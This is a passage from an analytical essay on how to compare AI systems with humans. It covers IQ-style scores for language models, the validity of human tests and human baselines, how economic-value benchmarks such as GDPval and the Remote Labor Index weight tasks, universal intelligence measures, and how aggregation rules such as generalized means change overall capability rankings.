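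The cap of 3 is meant to stop one extreme result from dominating the rest, as the calculator's arithmetic did in the earlier example. Morris and colleagues admit that it is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile, which would be 2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations. The cap makes no difference in their example, because a perfect score is worth only +2.50 on the AIME and +1.57 on the puzzles. A system that got every question right would therefore have a jaggedness index of 0.47, even though it had no weaknesses on either test.

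### IQ scores for AI

IQ tests also measure distance from an average. The designers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average score at 100 and make each standard deviation worth 15 points. About one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, which is at least two standard deviations above the average.

In May 2026 the engineer and investor Ryan Shea was attracting attention with AI IQ, a website that estimates IQs for more than 50 language models. According to VentureBeat (2026), the site at the time grouped 12 benchmarks into four dimensions (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning), converted each benchmark score into an IQ with "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", and averaged the four dimensions. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an IQ of about 136 and GPT-4 Turbo, from October 2023, an IQ of about 75.

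A person with an IQ of 136 has outscored about 99% of the sample, but GPT-5.5's 136 doesn't mean that, because Shea set the conversion curves by hand. The site shows the shape of each curve, but the raw data and exact formulas aren't public, so outsiders can't check which people, if any, a score of 136 refers to. The estimate also depends on how many tests somebody has run on the model, because the site deliberately marks models down for missing results.

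Averaging four IQs doesn't produce an IQ either. Few people are exceptional in four areas, so someone who averages 136 across four tests is rarer than someone who scores 136 on one. If each pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5 among people, the standard deviation of a person's average would be about 12 points instead of 15, and an average of 136 would correspond to an overall IQ of about 146. A test designer would use data from the sample to make this adjustment, which a simple average omits.

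The benchmarking site AI IQ describes the IQ scale as a metaphor, according to the trade article *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale*. Read as a metaphor, the site is a convenient summary of benchmark results. Its critics on social media mostly objected that one number hides how uneven the models' abilities are.

Another website, TrackingAI, gives models a real IQ test, the 35 picture puzzles that Mensa Norway publishes online. Bug's Croatian article *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure. Models that can read images get the original puzzles, while the others get written descriptions. If a model refuses to answer, TrackingAI may ask it up to ten times.

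Scores depended heavily on the test's format. *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026), from the Turkish newspaper Ekonomim, lists April 2026 results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 145 with pictures and 73 with verbal descriptions. Those scores would put a person in the top 0.2% or the bottom 4%. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 82 with pictures and 130 with verbal descriptions. The human norms come from people who looked at the pictures, so they don't apply to the verbal version.

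Models may also have seen the public puzzles and their answers during training, so TrackingAI keeps a second set offline. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 became the first model to pass 130 on this set, scoring 136, according to the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). Two models had already reached 145 on the public test in April. Familiarity with the public questions could explain the gap, but the private set may also be harder.

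### Does a human scale fit a model?

A test designed for people may measure something else in a model, even if the questions are secret and the sample is well chosen. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare giving a model such a test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had stopped working.

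They explain the problem with a standard model of test answers:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the underlying trait, such as reasoning ability, αᵢ is the expected score at a trait level of zero, λᵢ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and εᵢ is random noise. Designers estimate α and λ from people's answers. A fair comparison of two groups requires "measurement invariance", which means that members with the same trait level have the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to, or F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ) for any group g. If a picture puzzle mostly tests reasoning in people but eyesight in a model, λ differs between the two groups, and the same score means different things. Claude's 48-point gap between words and pictures looks like an example of this.

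Totals can also be similar for uninteresting reasons. Personality questionnaires often ask people to rate statements from 1 to 5, and they reverse the scoring on some, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" counts against being outgoing. A model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. The model would seem to have a typical human personality, even though its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

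Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models psychological tests for sexism, racism and morality, and found that the scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks. Some of the correlations were negative. The result shows that a test validated on people needs validating again on models, but it doesn't prove that reasoning tests fail in the same way, because these tests measure attitudes.

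Romero and colleagues are more optimistic about putting people and AI on a common scale. They cite research on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where questions that were harder for people also tended to be harder for language models. This supports using difficulty as a common measure for at least some tasks, but it doesn't establish measurement invariance, because two groups can find the same questions hard for different reasons. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can show something about what the models can do. A model may have outscored 99% of people on a set of puzzles, but nobody has yet supplied the evidence needed to say that it has the reasoning ability of someone with an IQ of 136.

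### Missing baselines

Many tests have no human score to compare with. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition, so researchers would have to build tests in these areas before they could collect human scores.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why they lack one, offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement, and justify that choice. Earlier models' scores are easy to collect, but they show only whether a model has improved, not whether it performs as well as people.

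Romero and colleagues try to estimate the missing baseline. They start with questions that some known group has answered, such as 15-year-olds in an international school survey. They describe that group and the world's population to a language model, and ask it what share of everyone alive would answer correctly. A question's difficulty level is L = −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is the base of the scale. If B is 10, one person in 10 can answer a level 1 question and one in 100 can answer a level 2 question.

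They found that a single base doesn't fit every ability. Moving up one level cut the estimated share of people who succeed by a factor of about 32 for volume (questions that are hard because there is so much to get through), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge, but made almost no difference for comprehension. A level 4 score in volume would therefore be far rarer among people than a level 4 score in knowledge, and a profile drawn on the uncorrected scales would mislead.

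Nobody can check an estimate for the whole world directly, so Romero and colleagues tested the method on groups where they knew the answer. They gave language models the results for a subgroup, such as one sex or one country, and asked for the result for everyone who took the test. On a set of verbal and number puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup results. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The estimates also tracked the true results less closely (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made things worse. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that the models have Western biases, and the errors grew with cultural distance, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to represent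 all of humanity.

### When models outgrow human tests

Better human baselines won't help once a model outscores everyone. On a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195, so an IQ of 250 wouldn't correspond to anybody.

*Measuring ASI*, an early 2026 blog post by 12 Grams of Carbon, argues that people can test AI only on what people already know, and suggests that a superintelligent AI should test us instead. The AI would have to write questions that no human can answer, even an expert with a search engine and other AI models. It would hold the answer key, and people would have to be able to check and understand the answers once they saw them. The post argues that any agent that could write such a test is obviously superintelligent.

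An ordinary computer can already meet those conditions. It can pick two secret prime numbers of 400 digits each, multiply them, and ask for the two primes. Nobody can find the answer, but anyone with the answer key can check it by multiplication. To exclude such tricks, the author later required the AI to solve its own test without the key.

The amended test would be real evidence of superhuman ability at something, but the AI could choose its best subject. A program that had discovered a fast way to find prime factors would pass even if, like the calculator, it could do nothing else. The test also wouldn't show how far ahead of us the AI was.

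The premise is also too strong. People can set questions they can't answer, as mathematicians do when they publish an unsolved problem, and a computer can check a proposed proof line by line. So people can keep choosing the questions after they can no longer answer them, at least in subjects where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. This works much less well for business strategy or legal advice, where people may disagree about which answer is better even after reading both.

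## Weighting tasks by importance

Good human baselines show how a model compares with people at each task. An overall comparison also needs a view on how much each task matters. The obvious proposal is that a system's overall capability is the balance of its strengths and weaknesses, with the more important tasks counting for more:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is the system's score on task i, wᵢ is that task's weight, and the weights add up to 1.

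Suppose an AI scores 95 out of 100 on writing tasks, 60 on planning and 20 on working with images, while a person scores 60 on all three. The person's weighted average is 60 whatever the weights are. The AI is 35 points ahead on writing and 40 behind on images, so its average is higher only if the weight on writing is more than 40/35, or 8/7, of the weight on images. They tie on planning, so the weight on planning affects the size of the gap but not which average is higher.

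| Weights (writing, planning, images) | AI | Person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One third each | 58.3 | 60 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 62 | 60 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 54.5 | 60 |

Starting from equal weights, moving about 2.2 percentage points of weight from images to writing ties the AI with humans, and moving any more puts it ahead. Few people's opinions about importance are that precise, so the source of the weights matters a great deal.

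### Equal shares

Equal weighting isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. This applies to the 57% "AGI score" mentioned earlier, which weights its ten abilities equally. If a tester splits writing into essays and reports, and the AI scores 95 on both, its average over four groups rises to 67.5 and it easily beats the person. If the tester instead splits images into drawing and reading charts, and the same AI scores 20 on both, its average falls to 48.75.

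There is no standard list of tasks to settle how to weight them. Morris and colleagues note that leading theories of human cognition have about ten to twenty top-level abilities, while O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, has 232 work activities and the European Commission's list has about 14,000 skills. Weighting every entry equally would mean something different on each list.

### Two tests built from paid work

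Economic value is an attractive alternative because a price is at least evidence that somebody wanted the work enough to pay for it. Two tests take this approach.

OpenAI named its GDPval test after gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025). According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the test covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, experts from the same occupation compare unlabelled pieces of work by a model and a professional,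 and choose the better one or call a tie.

GDP and wages determine which occupations get into GDPval, but they don't affect how much each one counts. Every occupation supplies the same number of tasks, and the cheapest task in the full set, worth $8.53, counts as much as the most expensive, worth $32,028.70. The models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested did best on tasks that take people less than two hours, so weighting the tasks by value would probably have lowered their scores. The strongest models were close to parity with people in government, retail and wholesale trade, but well behind in some other sectors.

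The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. They include 3D product models, architectural drawings, videos, sound effects and data analysis. For each project, the professional supplied the client's instructions, the finished work, and the time and cost. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

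The two tests gave very different results from the start. The February figures in the table come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison by two Epoch AI researchers.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 1,320, mostly research and writing | 240, mostly design, video, audio and other multimedia work |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
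| Best result, autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The GDPval scores combine wins and ties, which makes them roughly comparable with the automation rate.

Both have risen since. The RLI record reached 15.8% with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The figure was still 16.1% when the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported it in July. OpenAI now also uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on that test than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

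In February 2026, someone who looked only at GDPval could have concluded that AI had overtaken professionals, while someone who looked only at the RLI could have concluded that it was nearly useless. The results differ mainly because GDPval tasks mostly call for documents and spreadsheets, while RLI projects mostly call for pictures, video and 3D models, which AI at the time handled much less well. The length of the projects doesn't seem to be a reason, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the RLI don't fall as the time a professional needs goes up, and if anything rise slightly.

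The kinds of failure also differed between the two tests. When experts re-examined the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. On the RLI, evaluators found that about 36% of AI submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files.

Some of those early failures came from the working conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, models in the original runs had one hour and little of the relevant software. In the July runs, they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each draft. So part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% comes from better equipment, although human freelancers have that equipment too.

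Both tests also leave out a lot of work, which gives that work a weight of zero. The RLI excludes projects that evaluators couldn't judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming, and those that require working with a client or a team. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on conversations, confidential personal data or proprietary software. Neither includes physical work.

These choices matter for OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work". Suppose the economy consisted only of work like GDPval's and work like the RLI's. With the February scores of 74% and 4%, AI would match professionals on more than half of the work only if at least 66% of it resembled GDPval's. Nobody has measured that share, and the two scores came from different models, so even this simplified question has no clear answer.

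Weights can also change how the models rank against one another. Mazeika and colleagues reported both the share of RLI projects that each agent completed and the total price of those projects. The project counts in the table are derived from the shares.

| Agent | Projects completed (of 240) | Value of those projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 6 | $1,720 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | $1,280 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | $858 |
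| GPT-5 | 4 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | $210 |

Grok 4 ranks above GPT-5 when projects are weighted equally, but below it when they are weighted by dollar value. The 240 projects were worth $143,991 in total, and Manus completed 2.5% of them but only 1.2% of the work by value. The systems completed so few projects that one additional success on an expensive project could have changed much of the ranking.

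### Why prices are unstable weights

A more basic problem is that AI changes the prices used as weights. Morris and colleagues warn that advanced AI will probably have a profound effect on the economic value of tasks. If AI makes a task cheap, the task loses value, and a value-weighted score gives AI less credit for doing it well.

In the three-group example, suppose clients spend $40 on writing, $30 on planning and $30 on images, which gives the weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The AI leads 62 to 60. Its skill at writing then halves the price of writing, and clients buy the same amount, so they now spend $20 on it. The weight on writing drops to 0.25 and the other two rise to 0.375. The AI's total falls to 53.75, and the person is now ahead, although neither has become better or worse at anything.

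The lower price can also raise the AI's total. If clients respond by buying three times as much writing, they spend $60 on it, so the weight on writing rises to 0.5 and the AI's total to 67.5.

Data from Upwork suggest that both things happen. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for the work most exposed to AI fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper work. But the Chinese technology article *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average pay per contract fell by 13%. Together, these changes imply that total spending on this work rose by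 about 65%. The category would therefore become less important if weighted by price per contract, but more important if weighted by total spending.

Economists call this the index number problem. To measure how much the cost of living has risen in twenty years, a statistician has to price a basket of goods, but what people buy has changed over that time. The old basket and the new one give different answers, and neither is simply correct.

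Mazeika and colleagues keep the basket fixed. Their "autoflation" measure is the percentage fall in the cost of finishing the same set of projects when each one goes to whoever can do it acceptably for the lowest price, whether human or AI:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest acceptable worker ÷ total cost using people)

If two projects cost $200 and $800 when people do them, and an AI can do only the first, for $50, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $850, so autoflation is 15%. Keeping the same basket of projects makes results from different years comparable, but the basket grows out of date. Most of the RLI prices with known dates come from the five years before the test and are not adjusted for inflation.

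Even a stable market price is an imperfect guide to importance. Looking after your own child has no market price, so a test that weighted tasks by price would give it zero weight.

### Weighting by use

Another option is to weight each task by how often people use AI for it. Morris and colleagues think this could be especially useful to policymakers, but they note that it will lag behind events. This weighting is also circular, because people tend to give an AI the tasks it does well. If they used the AI in the example 70% of the time for writing, 20% for planning and 10% for images, it would score 80.5 and look far more capable than the person, largely because its users had learned to avoid the tasks it does badly.

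Weighting tasks by what people do in their jobs avoids this circularity. GDPval did something similar when choosing occupations. It weighted each occupation's tasks by O*NET's ratings of their relevance, importance and frequency, and kept the occupation only if at least 60% of its weighted work was digital. But a survey of present-day jobs gives no weight to work that nobody does yet.

### Weighting by simplicity

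Economic value and use both depend on a particular society at a particular time. In 2007 Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed weights that depend on neither. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

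- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. It could describe a person, a chess program or a language model.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
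- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it to a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall intelligence.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and a total can't be split equally among infinitely many things. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Because simpler environments count for more, an agent that expects simple patterns should usually score well.

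The formula handles narrow systems sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight and Deep Blue earns little reward on other tasks. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic learning program, which only keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward, would score higher.

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure is less suitable for comparing AI with people. Nobody can exactly calculate K, the length of an environment's shortest description, so any score is an approximation. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe also counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Running a hospital would take far more than 100 bits to describe, so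 being good at it would add almost nothing to the score.

The deepest problem is that the weights can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice hardly matters, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by no more than a constant. But K is an exponent in the formula. If a new machine adds 20 bits to one environment's complexity and none to another's, the first environment's weight falls by a factor of about a million relative to the second's.

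Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later showed how much the choice of weights can change an agent's score. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when the test uses the same reference machine as the agent. They took AIXI's first move and constructed an environment that never pays any reward after that move and pays the full reward after any other. They then gave this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight and shared the remaining 0.1% among all environments as before. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that opens with a different move scores at least 0.999. The new weights still meet the formal requirements, because every environment has some weight and the total is no more than 1.

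Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

They accept that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, and the result doesn't show that a ranking based on an ordinary programming language would put a do-nothing program above a person. But nobody has found a principle for picking out the natural machines. One attempt was to take a long-run average over all machines, according to how easily they imitate one another, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine.

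### Rival scoring models

Even a purely mathematical weighting contains an arbitrary choice, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued in February 2026 that every weighting does. They imagine someone who, as carefully as possible, sorts all cognitive tasks into types, gives each type a weight, measures how well a system does at each, and combines the results into a score. The combining rule might even give a low score to any system that is hopeless at something important, however good it is elsewhere. Suppose this model, Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

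They argue this because each step involves a choice, and nothing in the world makes one option correct. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no single correct way to sort them into types or to say how much each type matters. They add that a single general ability behind all the skills could partly solve the problem, but they doubt that one exists. The three-group example is a small version of their argument, in which equal weights correspond to Model X and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to Model Y.

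This is persuasive for exact scores and close contests. No one could defend 3.56 against 3.4, or 62 against 60. "Always" is harder to defend, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't prove that a rival exists in every case. It is difficult to think of a plausible Model Y that puts the calculator ahead of a person. They themselves say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This covers only breadth, but if a comparison of breadth holds when the metric changes, some other comparisons may too.

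### Weights for a purpose

One reply is that weights can come from what somebody wants to know rather than from the nature of intelligence. A publisher whose work is 60% writing, 30% planning and 10% images would give the AI in the example 77 points against the person's 60. An animation studio whose work is 10% writing, 30% planning and 60% images would give it 39.5. Both firms are right, and neither needs a universal weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could hardly object, since they say that general intelligence is relative to the goals and environments of interest.

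Morris and colleagues apply the same idea to the choice of tasks. They suggest that researchers tracking progress towards AGI may prefer a list of cognitive abilities, people choosing a product may prefer practical skills, and policymakers may prefer a measure based on how people actually use AI.

However, this reply does not provide an overall comparison as most people understand it. The publisher learns only which of the two is better for a publisher. Someone who says that AI has overtaken humans usually means more than that, and would have to say whose purposes count and how to combine them, which is the original problem again.

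### Verdicts that survive a change of weights

The economist Amartya Sen faced a similar problem in his work on inequality, where reasonable measures may rank the same two countries in opposite ways. He proposed ranking a pair only when all the reasonable measures agree and leaving other pairs unranked, which gives a partial ordering.

Suppose everyone agrees that each of the three task groups deserves between 20% and 50% of the weight. Depending on the weights, the AI's total can be anywhere from 47 to 69.5, while the person's is always 60, so the two are unranked. If the AI's image score rises from 20 to 50, its lowest possible total is 62, so it is ahead under every permitted weighting. Any image score above 46 would guarantee a lead. With a score of 50, the AI would still be worse than the person at images and so wouldn't dominate, but everyone who accepted the range would have to agree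 that it was ahead overall.

The RLI results work the same way. If we treat the number of projects and their value as the two reasonable measures, they agree on 14 of the 15 pairs of agents, counting a tie on one measure as agreement. Manus is first on both and Gemini 2.5 Pro is last on both. Only Grok 4 and GPT-5 remain unranked relative to each other.

People can disagree about which weightings are reasonable, but a range is usually easier to agree on than exact weights, because someone who prefers 30% for writing and someone who prefers 45% can both accept a range that includes both. But the wider the range, the fewer pairs of agents we can rank. With no limits on the weights, we can rank one agent above another only if it dominates the other, and on a long enough list of tasks, none does. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every environment a computer could simulate, no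 agent dominates any other. For any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that rewards one and punishes the other from the moment their actions diverge. Any ranking of AI and people therefore depends on ruling out some tasks as unimportant.

### Clear cases and uneven abilities

An unranked pair might be impossible to compare, or just hard to compare. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in 1997 that we shouldn't be too quick to assume that comparison is impossible. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, whom Chang calls Talentlessi, so the difference between music and sculpture can't by itself prevent a comparison. Chang then considers a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't make a comparable pair incomparable, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too,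 even though it seems hard to say which of them was more creative.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A person is clearly more capable overall than a calculator, despite their very different abilities. We could add modest skills to the calculator one at a time until it had the abilities of a current language model. If no single addition made the comparison impossible, we could compare the model with a person.

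The weak point is the assumption about small steps. Removing one grain of sand from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Comparability could fade gradually in the same way. The clear cases still show that unevenness alone doesn't rule out an overall comparison, so AI's jaggedness isn't enough reason to reject one.

Chang's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because she thinks two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls this fourth possibility being "on a par". Suppose a careful judge can't say whether the AI in the example or the person is more capable, and the AI's image score goes up from 20 to 21. If the two had been equal, this improvement would have put the AI ahead. If the judge still can't say, and isn't missing some information, the two weren't equal before. Weighted averages can't express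 this, because one is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

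## Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

People who agree on the weights can still disagree about an overall comparison, because they may combine the scores differently. Suppose two systems take four tests that everyone considers equally important. One scores 90, 90, 90 and 10, and the other scores 70 on all four, so both average 70. Whether they are equally capable depends on compensation, which is how much a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another.

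An ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, lets strengths fully make up for weaknesses. A system that scores 90 on three tests and 10 on a fourth averages 70, the same as a system that scores 70 on all four. Other ways of combining the scores lower the uneven system's result. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, gives it 52. The harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals, gives it 30. The minimum, which is just the worst score, gives it 10. The even system gets 70 under every rule.

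Someone who uses the geometric mean is treating the uneven system as equal to one that scores 52 on everything, while someone who uses the minimum is treating it as equal to one that scores 10 on everything.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

The 57% "AGI score" for GPT-5 comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results and that most major IQ tests now follow. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). Hendrycks and colleagues left out six, including smell, touch and movement, and adapted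 the rest into ten abilities for machines.

Each ability is worth 10 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues divide among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point, so it got 7.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
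| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

When points are added up, a strength in one area can fully make up for a weakness in another. The same is true in many of the statistical models that fit one score to a large set of benchmarks. But here the points for each area are capped. A model that knows far more than any educated adult still gets no more than 10 for general knowledge, so superhuman strengths can't make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the way the calculator's arithmetic did before its credit was capped.

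Adding up the scores fits poorly with how Hendrycks and colleagues describe intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest components limit its power however good the other parts are. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an essay that Hendrycks helped to draft, write that the full system is arguably "only as strong as its weakest link". If that is right, a sum is the wrong way to combine the scores. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that borrowing the list of abilities from an existing theory stops anyone from dropping the ones a model is bad at, but that the weights and the rule for combining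 scores are still a matter of choice.

The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, published in November, still used their table for its frontier model. Newer systems would do better on some rows. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra's scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 72.6% on a test of computer use. But it also found that many abilities researchers have proposed as signs of general intelligence had not been tested directly on that model. The table is therefore useful mainly for seeing how the combining rule works.

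### Making weaknesses cost more

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability across the board, and that an average can make a system look general when it fails completely at something essential. He replaces the sum with a formula that covers all the kinds of average above, known as the generalized mean:

M(p) = [ (1/n) Σ max(sᵢ, ε)^p ]^(1/p)

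Here sᵢ is the score on ability i as a fraction of human level, n is the number of abilities, and ε is a floor of 0.000001 that replaces any score of zero. The exponent p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0, where the geometric mean takes its place. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

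A low exponent is strict because it makes low scores count for more. At p = −1, the formula replaces each score with its reciprocal, so a 10 becomes 0.1 and a 90 becomes about 0.011. The one bad score among the four in the uneven profile then makes up three-quarters of the sum of the reciprocals.

Fourati averages M(p) over every exponent p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. The two GPT columns in the table are his figures. He uses 58 for GPT-5, one point above the current total.

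| Exponent | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70, 70, 70, 70 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (arithmetic) | 70 | 70 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 70 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric) | 52 | 70 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 40 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic) | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 51 | 70 | 7 | 24 |

On the arithmetic mean, GPT-5 is more than halfway to a well-educated adult, while on Fourati's averaged measure the same model is less than a quarter of the way.

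Two systems can also change order. Fourati also applied the formula to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared its Gemini 3 Pro with other late-2025 models. The means below are calculated from the scores he lists.

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9 | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5 | 42.3 | 16.8 |

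GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the ordinary average but loses to it on the other two, in large part because it scored 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Claude scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro comes first under every rule, even though it doesn't dominate either rival, since both narrowly beat it on a coding test.

A single low score can also dominate a harmonic mean. GPT-5.1's lowest score was 1%, on a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, and it accounts for over 60% of the sum of reciprocals that pulls the model's mean in the harmonic column down to 10.8. Most people would presumably get none of those problems right. A rule this strict makes sense only if a capable system must be able to do everything on the list, and benchmark lists usually include items chosen because they are hard.

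### One zero

Almost all of the drop in GPT-5's score comes from its zero for long-term memory storage. The geometric mean of its other nine scores is 59, close to their arithmetic mean of 64. Including the zero lowers the geometric mean to 16.

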